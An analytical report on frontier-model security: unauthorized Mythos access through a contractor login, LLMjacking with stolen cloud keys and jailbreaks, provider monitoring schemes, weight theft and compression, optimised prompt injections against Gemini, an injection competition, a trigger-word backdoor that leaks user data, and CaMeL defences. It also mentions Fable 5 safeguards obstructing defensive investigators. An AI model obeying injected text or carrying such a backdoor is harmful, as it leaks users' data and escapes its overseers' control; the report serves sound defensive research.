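Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, which quotes Bloomberg's story at length, gives the source's account of how the group got access. The forum was a Discord channel whose members hunt for information about unreleased models. One member evaluated Anthropic's models for a contractor and had permission to use some of them. The group guessed Mythos's online location from the format Anthropic had used for other models. The source said the breach at Mercor had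 revealed this format.

If this is right, the group did not need to exploit a software flaw. The contractor's login was genuine, and the system apparently checked that the contractor worked for an approved vendor but not whether they were allowed to use Mythos. If the system had required a separate permission for each model, the guess would not have given the group access.

Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* overstates Mercor's role by blaming a chain of breaches that ran from LiteLLM to Mercor to Anthropic. Mercor's data supplied a naming pattern, which someone who already worked with Anthropic's models might have guessed. The pattern would probably have been of very little use without the contractor's login.

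### What Anthropic confirmed

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It told CBS News that it had found no breach outside that environment and no compromise of its own systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. This confirms that there was an investigation, but not that the access took place. The other evidence varies in strength:

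| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The group could use Mythos | Screenshots and a live demonstration |
| It got in through a vendor's system | The source; Anthropic was investigating this route |
| It used details from the Mercor breach | The source only |
| It sent no prompts about hacking | The source only |
| It could also use other unreleased Anthropic models | The source only |
| Anthropic's own systems were unaffected | Anthropic only |

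The source said the group had used the model to build simple websites and had avoided cybersecurity tasks so that Anthropic would not notice them. This is plausible, since hobbyists who want to try a new model have good reason to avoid attention. But the source also had an interest in making the group look harmless. Anthropic or the vendor could check this account if they kept logs.

Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation, so outsiders do not know how many people used Mythos or when they lost access. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, wrote on April 23 that the group still had access, but he was repeating Bloomberg's story from two days earlier, so his article does not show that Anthropic left the route open after learning of it.

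David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies could probably use the model. He also argued that if a random Discord group had got in, China must have done so already. The first point is convincing, but the second is a guess. RAND's list of attacks includes bribery and planted job candidates, so a state could have obtained a contractor's login, but the Discord group's success is not evidence that one did.

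### What access gives without the weights

Members of the group could use Mythos only while the login worked, and Anthropic or its vendor could log their requests and close the account. Unlike someone who had stolen the weights, they could not keep or retrain the model.

A user can keep using the model's output after losing access, though. Mozilla used a preview of Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. A hostile user could have spent the same two weeks collecting flaws in other programs, then exploited them after losing the account. For an attacker who wants to break into one company, a few weeks of access might be almost as useful as the weights, which take expensive hardware to run. Closing the account would stop the search, but the flaws already found would remain exploitable until they were patched. A user could also save the model's answers for distillation, although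 a few people sharing a login would collect far less than the campaigns Anthropic has described.

By June, about 150 organisations had early access to Mythos, including the South Korean company SK Telecom. That month, the White House asked Anthropic to remove SK Telecom, reportedly over alleged ties to China, and Anthropic did so immediately, according to Slashdot's *The Korean Telecom Giant At the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy*, which quotes Wired. SK Telecom denied having such ties, according to The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials*.

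On June 12 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Mythos and from Fable 5, a related, more widely sold model. The order covered immigrants in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic would have struggled to check every user's nationality without invading their privacy, so it switched both models off for everyone until July 1. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* links the order to a suspicion that a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos, but it was unclear which group it was or how it had got in.

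A provider can therefore withdraw a hosted model from everyone more easily than it can exclude certain people, because excluding them requires knowing who is using each account.

### LLMjacking

Criminals use other people's accounts on a much larger scale. In May 2024 the security company Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking for using stolen cloud credentials to run AI models at the victim's expense.

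An early experiment by another security company, Permiso, shows how this works. Krebs on Security (2024) reports that Permiso had investigated thefts at several organisations but could not see what the thieves were doing, because none of the victims had turned on full logging of prompts and answers. So it published one of its own AWS keys on GitHub, with logging turned on. Within minutes, someone was using the key to run a chat service that offered sexual role-play, some of it about child abuse. Over two days, the service made more than 75,000 successful requests to Amazon's hosted-model service, Bedrock. The thieves relied on jailbreaks to get past the models' refusals.

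AWS noticed the exposed key, warned Permiso and automatically restricted what the key could do. The key could no longer create new accounts, for example, but it still worked on Bedrock. AWS closed this gap around the time Permiso published its findings. AWS objected that the researchers had deliberately ignored good security practice. That is true, but employees also publish keys by accident, and thieves can find those just as fast.

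Permiso's bill was $3,500, or about $1,750 a day. Sysdig's figures are far higher because they estimate the potential cost of a theft rather than a typical victim's bill. Sysdig first estimated a worst case of $46,000 a day, then raised the potential cost to more than $100,000 a day in *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024).

Thieves also sell access to people a provider has banned and to customers in sanctioned countries. LLMjacking therefore lets people evade restrictions on who may use a model, as well as avoid paying. Some thieves, including those who stole keys in the Dragos study, try to enable models that the account's owner has never used.

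Sysdig writes that by 2025 the trade had become an industrial black market. Sellers ran servers that passed their customers' requests through stolen accounts, and they dealt in billions of stolen tokens. Attackers then began targeting models that organisations run on their own machines too, and in June 2026 Sysdig described an operation that had moved on to autonomous hacking agents. The weights of a self-hosted model are often free to download, so the thief mainly gains someone else's computing power.

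Business Standard (2026) describes an August case in which an attacker used several models in several regions and sent small test requests to check that the service was still available. Someone reselling access would need to know this, but the report does not show that the attacker was doing so, and it does not give the final bill.

### Controls on accounts and vendors

Providers can require customers to prove their identity. This makes it harder for a banned user to open an account, but not to rent a stolen one, because the real owner has already passed the check. An identity check would probably not have kept the Discord group out, since the contractor whose login they used had a genuine job.

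*Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), by the security advisory firm IANS, recommends keeping vendors' systems separate, using short-lived credentials, logging which model each user accesses, and removing contractors' access when their work ends.

Short-lived credentials would help most against LLMjacking. If a key expires after an hour, one that an employee leaves on GitHub soon becomes useless, although the thieves Permiso observed needed only minutes to start. Such credentials would have done less against the Discord group, because a contractor who still has the job can log in again and get a new key.

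A log of which model each user accessed would have been more useful than a filter that looked only for hacking requests. The group was building harmless websites, so the filter would have found nothing. The log would still have exposed the group, because an evaluator's account that opens an unreleased model without being assigned to it looks suspicious whatever its prompts contain.

RAND advises limiting the number of people with access to a model's weights, but limiting the number who can use the model is much harder. Project Glasswing was meant to let engineers at many companies search their own software for flaws. With thousands of possible users, Anthropic has to expect that some unauthorized people will obtain logins, and it needs a way to detect them.

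Logging can also deter thieves. Permiso found that some resellers' software checks whether stolen accounts record prompts and avoids those that do. This protects customers who turn logging on, but the thieves may move on to someone who has not. The logs also contain the customer's own prompts, which many companies do not want anyone to store.

### Monitoring without keeping the data

This conflict arose in practice with Fable 5. From June 9, 2026, Anthropic required organisations with zero data retention (ZDR) to let it keep their data for 30 days if they wanted to use the model. This included organisations that used Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

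Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains why providers need records of activity over time. An attacker can split a job across many sessions and accounts so that no single exchange looks dangerous. Stolen credentials are also hard to detect unless the provider can compare an account's traffic with its normal behaviour. The LLMjacking cases support the second point, because a thief's requests can look ordinary individually but be very unusual for the company paying for them.

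Many customers, especially in regulated industries, could not easily accept the policy. A bank or law firm may have to tell its clients about every company that stores their data, and rules may limit who can read that data. In September 2026 Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), developed with more than 100 customers.

Suppose a bank uses Claude under EFS. The records needed for monitoring go into the bank's own cloud account, encrypted with keys the bank controls. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of the bank's traffic for signs of stolen credentials or serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. When it finds something, it alerts the bank, whose staff investigate, so no one at Anthropic has to read the prompts.

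Customers can choose separately whether to store the records themselves, whether to manage the keys, and whether to have only automated review. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storage and data transfer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer has to deal with the alerts. Staff may therefore cost more than storage and data transfer. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that an alert is useless unless it reaches someone who acts on it.

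Anthropic planned to introduce EFS in phases during the autumn and promised eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and 5.1 until EFS was ready. It therefore temporarily gave up the longer record that it had called necessary for those customers. Commercial pressure probably played a part, since Anthropic would otherwise have lost banks and hospitals as users of its best models.

### What customers must take on trust

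EFS changes where the records are stored, but Anthropic's monitoring software still has to read them to find patterns. The customer can withdraw the key, and the customer's keys and access logs can show when the software opened the records, but not what it did with the text afterwards. The customer has to trust Anthropic to keep no other copy and send out nothing except the alerts. Attestation could provide some evidence of which program reads the data, but Anthropic's announcement does not include it.

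Anthropic also says that its staff are not required to review flagged material, but that does not mean they never can. One of the organisations that helped design EFS mentions defining "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look", so human review may be allowed in some cases. A careful customer would want those cases specified in the contract.

Storing the records in the customer's cloud account creates another risk. LLMjackers steal cloud credentials, and one with wide permissions might let them read the stored prompts as well as use the model. Under strict ZDR, no prompts would be stored. Customers can reduce this risk by keeping the records in a separate account that the programs calling Claude cannot access.

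Alerting the customer works well when a thief has taken over its account, because the customer wants to stop the thief. It works badly when the customer itself is misusing the model. A company that secretly resold access, for example, would receive the warnings about its own buyers. Anthropic therefore depends on choosing trustworthy customers for EFS. Completing the application form does not guarantee access, according to Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*.

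OpenAI's similar system, Private Safety Processing, handles this differently. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI was testing it with early customers in August. The data can stay on the customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI can store it under keys that the customer controls. When the system detects misuse, it sends OpenAI a narrowly defined signal without the prompts or answers. OpenAI would therefore learn of suspected misuse even if the customer preferred to hide it, but might struggle to tell a false alarm from a real attack with so little information.

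## What keeping weights private achieves

Anthropic could switch off Mythos and Fable 5 in June 2026 because nobody outside the company and its cloud partners held the weights. If Anthropic had published them, the government's order would have closed Anthropic's own service, but anyone who had already downloaded a copy could have kept using it.

### What a developer loses with the weights

The main argument for private weights is that they let a developer correct its mistakes after a release. With a hosted model, the developer can watch for misuse, close accounts, and add a filter when someone discovers a new jailbreak. It can also withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with the prototype involved in the Hugging Face break-in. It can't do any of this to a copy that someone else runs. Whoever has the copy can choose whether to install a safer version, and a criminal has no reason to install one.

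Anyone with the weights can also remove a model's refusals. A developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests by adjusting its weights, and further training can reverse the adjustment. The intruder who installed a DeepSeek model without refusals at Prime Intellect did not have to retrain it, because the modified copy was already available to download.

Supporters of open weights accept much of this. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by August 3, concedes that developers can't control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risk, but only at certain chokepoints.

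Someone who steals a model's weights can keep them secret, so the attacker gains a powerful model and defenders gain nothing. Publishing the weights gives the model to both, and much of the case for openness depends on how defenders use it.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

In mid-July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. It ranked third on a test of work tasks from 44 occupations, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to News Anyway's *China's Open-Source AI Strategy Splits Silicon Valley Over Kimi K3* (2026). Within three days Moonshot had run short of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscribers. Krywko (2026) suggests in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that the shortage gave Moonshot a practical reason to publish the weights, since other companies could then run K3 on their own machines. Moonshot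 released them on July 27.

By then K3 was already controversial in Washington. GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reports that the White House was considering trade restrictions on Chinese AI labs and had accused Moonshot of distilling American models. Moonshot denied the accusation, and several researchers doubted that it was technically plausible.

Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, wrote that open-weight models discourage investment in AI. He suggested that the government's best move would be to create "regulatory risk" around Chinese ones, for example by having the Federal Reserve say in a bulletin that they may contain backdoors. He later called this a prediction rather than a recommendation. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called the idea "completely unacceptable" and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of wanting the government to remove their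 competition.

The open letter appeared on July 24. OpenAI and Anthropic were not among the first signatories, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. OpenAI had signed by August 3, but Anthropic had not. Both camps have money at stake, since Nvidia and Microsoft sell the chips and cloud services that open models run on, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed ones. Ball's point about investment is also commercial and has little to do with whether a model is dangerous.

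One of the letter's three security arguments is that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Hugging Face's investigation supports this. Yacine Jernite, the company's head of machine learning, told CNBC that it turned to GLM 5.2 only after the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 got in the way. But a less restricted hosted model could also have worked.

The signatories also argue that more people can find and fix the flaws in an open model, as they do with open-source software. The comparison is only partly right, because nobody can read billions of weights the way a programmer reads source code to find and correct a faulty line. However, outside researchers can run experiments on open weights that a hosted model does not allow.

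Their remaining argument is that closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. The earlier cases support this, but most of those failures were in the software around the model. A company that hosts an open-weight model needs similar software, and Together AI and NEAR AI both exposed customers' data while running such models.

### How much risk an open release adds

A week after K3's launch, Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* judged K3 to be far behind the best models at finding software flaws. It also said that Chinese open-weight models could not yet do much damage and that a ban would be impossible to enforce. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, is more worried about open models in general, but he also thinks K3 trailed the best closed models by at least four months and probably six.

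If they are right, K3 gave attackers little they could not already get from a hosted model, except freedom from filters and monitoring. But a developer has to judge this again for every release, and it cannot take the weights back if it judges wrongly. Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which has a high rating for cyberattacks, followed K3 within months.

Keeping the best weights private can give defenders time to prepare, even if open models later catch up. How much the delay helps depends on the danger. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected software makers first so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar model, and four to six months is enough to patch many programs. Safety advocates also worry that open models could help terrorists develop biological weapons. The delay helps less there, because people's vulnerability to such weapons can't be fixed in six months.

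*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reported that the US government had not restricted Chinese open-weight models, but that officials were discussing a rule that would make companies disclose their use of them. Such a rule would affect many companies. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of American traffic on OpenRouter in August, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

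### Slowing a theft with limits on outbound data

Model weights are large files, so a developer can make them harder to steal by limiting how fast data can leave its systems. Anthropic included such limits in the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections it activated in May 2025, which it designed for models that might help someone make biological or similar weapons. Some of these protections stop users from getting dangerous help, and the others protect the weights from non-state attackers. Anthropic's full report also lists controls on what software may run on staff computers, a formal process for changing systems, and approval by two people.

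The last of these exploits a difference in size. The time needed to copy a file is its size divided by the speed of the connection. A terabyte is 10¹² bytes, so at one megabyte (10⁶ bytes) a second it takes 10⁶ seconds, or 11.6 days:

| What leaves | Size | Time at one megabyte a second |
|---|---|---|
| A password | 20 bytes | Far less than a thousandth of a second |
| A confidential email | 5 kilobytes | 0.005 seconds |
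| A large mailbox | 5 gigabytes | 83 minutes |
| Weights of one terabyte | 1 terabyte | 11.6 days |
| A model of K3's size, at two bytes per parameter | 5.6 terabytes | 65 days |

A password fits into a single request, so no practical speed limit would protect it. Copying a whole mailbox takes long enough for an automatic alarm to go off, but probably not long enough for a person to read the alarm and respond.

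The limit on outgoing data can be strict only if the server's normal traffic is small. A server that sends 1,000 users 50 tokens a second each, at about four bytes per token, sends 200 kilobytes of text a second, so a limit of one megabyte a second would not affect it. In one set of estimates, however, a user who watches half an hour of generated video a day receives almost 40,000 times as much data as one who only reads text.

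Anthropic calls its first limits preliminary and expects to lower them until an attacker already inside its systems would find it very difficult to copy the weights before someone noticed. To set the limits, the company also had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which helps it detect other thefts.

A speed limit on the network does not stop an employee from carrying a storage device out of the building. The rule that two people must approve sensitive access protects better against that. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that the 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy keeps the ASL-3 measures and adds protection against insiders. The policy also recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive.

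### What compression does to the estimate

The 11.6-day figure applies if the thief copies the file at its full size. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tests how much smaller a thief could make it. Developers already compress models to run them more cheaply, but the compressed model must still work well and run quickly. A thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later with extra training.

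The researchers compressed two small open-weight models, which originally used 16 bits per parameter. They then retrained the models and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Reduction in size | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8 times | 56.5% | 55.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14 times | 56.5% | 54.9% |
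| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28 times | 56.5% | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5 times | 70.5% | 65.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7 times | 70.5% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.52 | 11 times | 70.5% | 48.5% |

Brown and colleagues describe the second row as 16-fold compression, but 16 bits divided by 1.15 is about 14. At 14-fold compression, copying the terabyte would take about 20 hours instead of 11.6 days.

The larger model lost much more of its ability, but the researchers retrained it on only a twentieth as much text, which may explain the difference. They suspect that larger models are easier to compress, and suggest that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 might shrink 160-fold. They base this estimate on how closely the compressed weights match the originals, and did not run the full tests of ability on that model. Their headline claim, that compression cuts the time needed to steal a model from months to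 days, assumes a 32-fold reduction of a model the size of GPT-4, and nobody knows how well such a copy would work.

Even with the 14-fold figure, a provider would have to lower the limit from one megabyte to about 72 kilobytes a second to make the theft last 11.6 days again. The server in the earlier example needs 200 kilobytes a second for its users' text, so that limit would interfere with the service.

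Delay also helps only if someone is monitoring for theft, so better monitoring makes the speed limit much more valuable. Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1% chance each day that the provider notices the theft. At that rate, the provider would have only about a 1% chance of noticing the uncompressed theft over its 11.6 days, so it would nearly always succeed too. If the daily chance were 5%, the provider would catch the uncompressed theft about 45% of the time and the compressed one about 4% of the time.

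The study also tested three ways to protect the weights. Training a model to be harder to compress made little difference, and an attacker could undo a scheme that kept rearranging the weights. The third method, which hid a code in one layer to record when and where the copy had been running, worked better. The researchers could still read the code after further training, but they did not test whether a thief could remove it deliberately. The code cannot prevent a theft, though it can help a developer recognise its model later and work out where the copy came from.

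### Do secret weights make injection harder?

The attacks on Copilot and Cline didn't require the models' weights, but having the weights might make such attacks more reliable. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the weights and can calculate how each change to an injected text affects the chance that the model follows it, so a program can search for the best wording. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send text and read the answers.

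*Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to refine prompt injections against Google's Gemini without access to its weights. Google let customers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples, and reported how far its answers were from the desired ones. The researchers asked for training steps so small that the model hardly changed. They then used the reported numbers to estimate how close the existing model was to obeying an injection and to choose the next change to the injection's text.

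They tried the method on 40 injections from a public collection:

| Version of the injection | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| As people had written it | 27.5% | 42.5% |
| With random additions | 43.8% | 61.3% |
| With additions guided by the training numbers | 63.5% | 82.0% |

The paper's summary rounds the Flash result up to 65%. The attacks cost less than $10 in total, although each took 16 hours on Pro and 60 hours on Flash. Many also worked on other Gemini models.

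The middle row matters most for judging the value of secrecy. For that row, the researchers made the same number of attempts but replaced the training numbers with random ones, then kept whatever worked best. This produced a little under half of the improvement, and an attacker could do it with ordinary queries. The rest came from information that Google had not meant to reveal. So hiding a model's inner workings makes injection harder, but even the unaided injections worked often enough to be dangerous.

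Google learned of the problem in November 2024 and fixed it in April 2025 by blocking very small training steps and reporting results only for groups of at least four examples. The fix gave customers less control over their training. OpenAI and Google had faced a similar tradeoff over the token scores that revealed a model's last layer.

### Secrecy or training?

A comparison of many models might seem to settle the question. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Each contestant controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email or a web page, and had to make the agent do something harmful. In nearly all scenarios the agent's reply also had to hide what it had done. The organisers later tried 2,679 of the successful attacks, or nearly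 as many, on every model. These are some of the results:

| Model | Weights | Successful attempts in the competition | Success of reused attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 1.0% | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 1.3% | – |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open | 4.8% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 8.5% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | Did not take part | 16% |
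| Amazon Nova 1 Premier | Closed | – | 51% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Open | – | 53% |

The most and least resistant models in the competition are both closed. The open-weight models did worse than Claude and GPT-5, but secrecy can't explain the difference, because contestants attacked every model through the same web page, without using its weights or knowing which model it was. Dziemian and colleagues attribute most of the variation to how each developer trains its models. General ability explained little. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 have similar scores on a hard science exam, yet contestants succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. Part of that gap comes from tasks that involve operating a computer screen, on which Gemini did especially badly and Kimi was not tested.

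Cisco's 2025 study *Death by a Thousand Prompts* supports the same conclusion. It tested multi-turn attacks on eight open-weight models, and success rates ranged from 26% to 93% depending on the model. Openness cannot explain this range, since all eight models have public weights. But the study tested no closed models, and its attacks came from the user rather than from a hostile email, so its figures are not comparable with the competition's.

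An attacker might also develop attacks on an open-weight model and then use them on a closed one. In the competition, this mostly failed against the best models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 worked on Claude Opus 4.5, though they succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on the more vulnerable models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus transferred much better, succeeding 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. People wrote all of these attacks by hand, so the results are weak evidence about attacks that a program has optimised using a model's weights.

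None of these studies attacked the same current model with and without access to its weights, which would be the best test of how much keeping weights private helps. On the present evidence, training makes more difference. Reused attacks succeeded about a third as often against Gemini 3 Pro as against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and both models' weights are private.

Keeping weights private also forces attackers to make every attempt on the provider's servers, where the provider can notice a customer who sends hundreds of similar injections. At a success rate of 0.5%, an attacker needs about 200 attempts on average. An attacker who had the weights could make those attempts in private and send only the one that works. This advantage depends on the provider monitoring for repeated attempts, and the 0.5% rate is only a rough guide because contestants knew more about the agent's task than most real attackers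 would.

### Who can change the weights

Even when anyone can read a model's weights, users need to know that nobody has tampered with the copy they run. A tampered copy could contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) trained backdoors into three open-weight models.

One of their examples is an assistant for people who care for relatives with Alzheimer's disease. It answers normally until a question contains an ordinary pair of words such as "caregiver" and "support". The model then looks up what it has stored about the user and sends it to the attacker inside a request that looks like a web search. The data leaves in a web address, as it did in EchoLeak, but the attacker doesn't have to send the victim anything because the instructions are already in the weights.

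The triggers worked more than 94% of the time. With two or three trigger words, the backdoor activated by mistake on at most 0.3% of ordinary questions. The models' scores on a general conversation test fell by less than 1%, so a company that checked only answer quality would probably not notice the backdoor. Two common filters did not prevent the leak because they scan incoming text for hostile content, and the leak occurred through an outgoing request.

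The researchers also estimate, by calculation rather than measurement, that the attacker could draw out 7.8 of ten personal details over five turns of conversation. This assumes that the user keeps answering the assistant's questions. If each turn has only a 50% chance of continuing the conversation usefully, the estimate falls to 2.6. The attack also requires an agent that can read stored personal data and contact any website. Zhang and Pei recommend separating those two abilities and limiting the agent to approved addresses.

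In a joint report with the House's select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. Uren calls this part of the report "handwavy", since the same could be true of any AI system. Zhang and Pei's experiment supports both points. It shows that ordinary tests can miss a backdoor, but the method works for anyone who can retrain a model and persuade others to download it. The experiment is not evidence that Moonshot or any other Chinese developer has planted a backdoor.

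DoorDash, one of the American companies that the committees questioned, checks its model files with cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes the hash. If an intruder at Hugging Face had replaced a popular model, users who compared its hash with one from the developer would have noticed. Comparing hashes cannot detect a backdoor that the original publisher put there, so DoorDash also treats the model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted.

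Customers of a closed model never receive the weights file, so they cannot calculate its hash. They depend on the provider to stop an intruder or a dishonest employee from altering the weights. Two-person approval and a formal process for changes, both part of ASL-3, can help prevent tampering as well as theft.

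## Limiting what an agent can do: CaMeL and other system defences

Good training and private weights make prompt injections fail more often, but large-scale tests have still found some that work on every leading model. A designer can also limit what the agent can do after an injection succeeds. David C recommends doing this with deterministic safeguards, which are ordinary program code that applies the same rule however an attacker words the request.

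The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning. Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich presented it in the 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It extends Willison's 2023 proposal to split an agent into one model that can act and another that reads untrusted text.

### How CaMeL handles a request

Suppose a user asks an agent to send the project plan to Bob, whose email address is in Monday's meeting notes. An ordinary agent reads the notes and then decides what to do next. If someone has added a line to the notes asking the agent to send the salary file to an outside address, it may do so, because the line is in the same prompt as the user's request.

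In CaMeL, the model that plans the work never sees the notes. It sees only the user's request and a description of the available tools, and it writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program would look roughly like this one, adapted from an example in *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026):

```
notes = read_file("Monday meeting notes")
address = ask_reader("Find Bob's email address", notes)
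plan = read_file("project plan")
send_email(to=address, attachment=plan)
```

The second line calls the other model, the reader, which sees the notes but has no tools. The reader can only return a value of the expected type, in this case an email address. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, runs the lines in order and makes the tool calls. It stores the address without showing it to the planning model.

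The interpreter also labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. When the program computes one value from another, the new value inherits the labels. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a short function that a developer has written for that tool. The policy checks the labels and allows or refuses the call. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a policy that lets private data go only to people who already have permission to read it.

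The outcome depends on what the notes contain:

| Notes contain | Ordinary agent | CaMeL without policies | CaMeL with the policy on readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's real address | Sends him the plan | Sends him the plan | Sends the plan if Bob may already read it, otherwise refuses |
| The real address and an instruction to send the salary file to an outsider | May send both files | Sends Bob the plan only | As above; the salary file stays put |
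| A false address for Bob | Sends the plan to the attacker | Sends the plan to the attacker | Refuses |

The instruction about the salary file fails even without a policy, because only the reader receives it and the program has no step that opens the salary file. This defence resembles the parameterised queries that prevent SQL injection, because in both the command is complete before the untrusted text arrives.

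The false address is harder to stop. Splitting the models does not help, because the program sends the plan to whatever address the model reading the notes returns. The attack fails only because the attacker is not on the list of people allowed to read the plan. But if Bob is new to the project, he isn't on that list either, and CaMeL blocks a legitimate request to send him the plan. The labels record that an address came from the notes, but they cannot show whether it is the right one.

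### AgentDojo: tasks completed and attacks stopped

Researchers usually test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent works with simulated tools. It has 97 harmless tasks in four settings: office work, Slack, banking and travel. It also has 35 attacker goals, such as stealing money, which are planted as instructions in the emails, files and web pages that the tools return. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives 949 attacked runs. Researchers count how many harmless tasks the agent completes and how often it does what the attacker wanted.

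Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each. Some of the attacked runs did not finish, so the totals in the last column differ:

| Model | Policies | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
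| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

The split between the two models stopped nearly all the attacks. In about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool that the user's task would never call, so the program had no step for the attacker to misuse. The policies stopped the few remaining attacks but cut the number of completed tasks almost in half. The size of that drop is uncertain because there were only 16 different tasks.

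Other tests give different figures for usefulness. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, cite a 67% completion rate on AgentDojo from the original study. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, while the paper's own defence completed 59. Researchers have less reason to tune a rival's system than their own. CaMeL's performance also depends heavily on setup. Its planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing that output, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of each tool's output format before CaMeL worked reasonably well.

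They also compared several models with and without CaMeL. For this they divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents, with a coordinating agent that hands out the work, and left the policies off. Each attack figure comes from 949 runs:

| Model | Harmless tasks completed without CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
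| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% | 0.5% |

CaMeL made a large difference for the two models that were easy to attack. Flash Lite's attack success rate was low even without CaMeL, probably because the model is less capable, and a model that fails at most of its user's tasks will also fail at many of the attacker's. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so AgentDojo can't show whether CaMeL makes it safer. The benchmark's attacks are also fixed texts that developers can study in advance. The better argument for CaMeL is that its design rules out some attacks however they are worded.

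On AssetOpsBench, a separate benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Stronger models write better programs in advance, so this loss may shrink as models improve.

### Tasks that CaMeL cannot make safe

Some tasks require the agent to follow instructions in untrusted text. A user might ask it to pay the bill in a certain file, and if an attacker has replaced the bill, the agent will pay the attacker. CaMeL's designers excluded this attack from what the system should prevent. Garby and colleagues consider it a limit of every defence that tracks where data comes from, since a real bill and a false one arrive in the same way. Such a defence can block the attack only by refusing all payments based on files.

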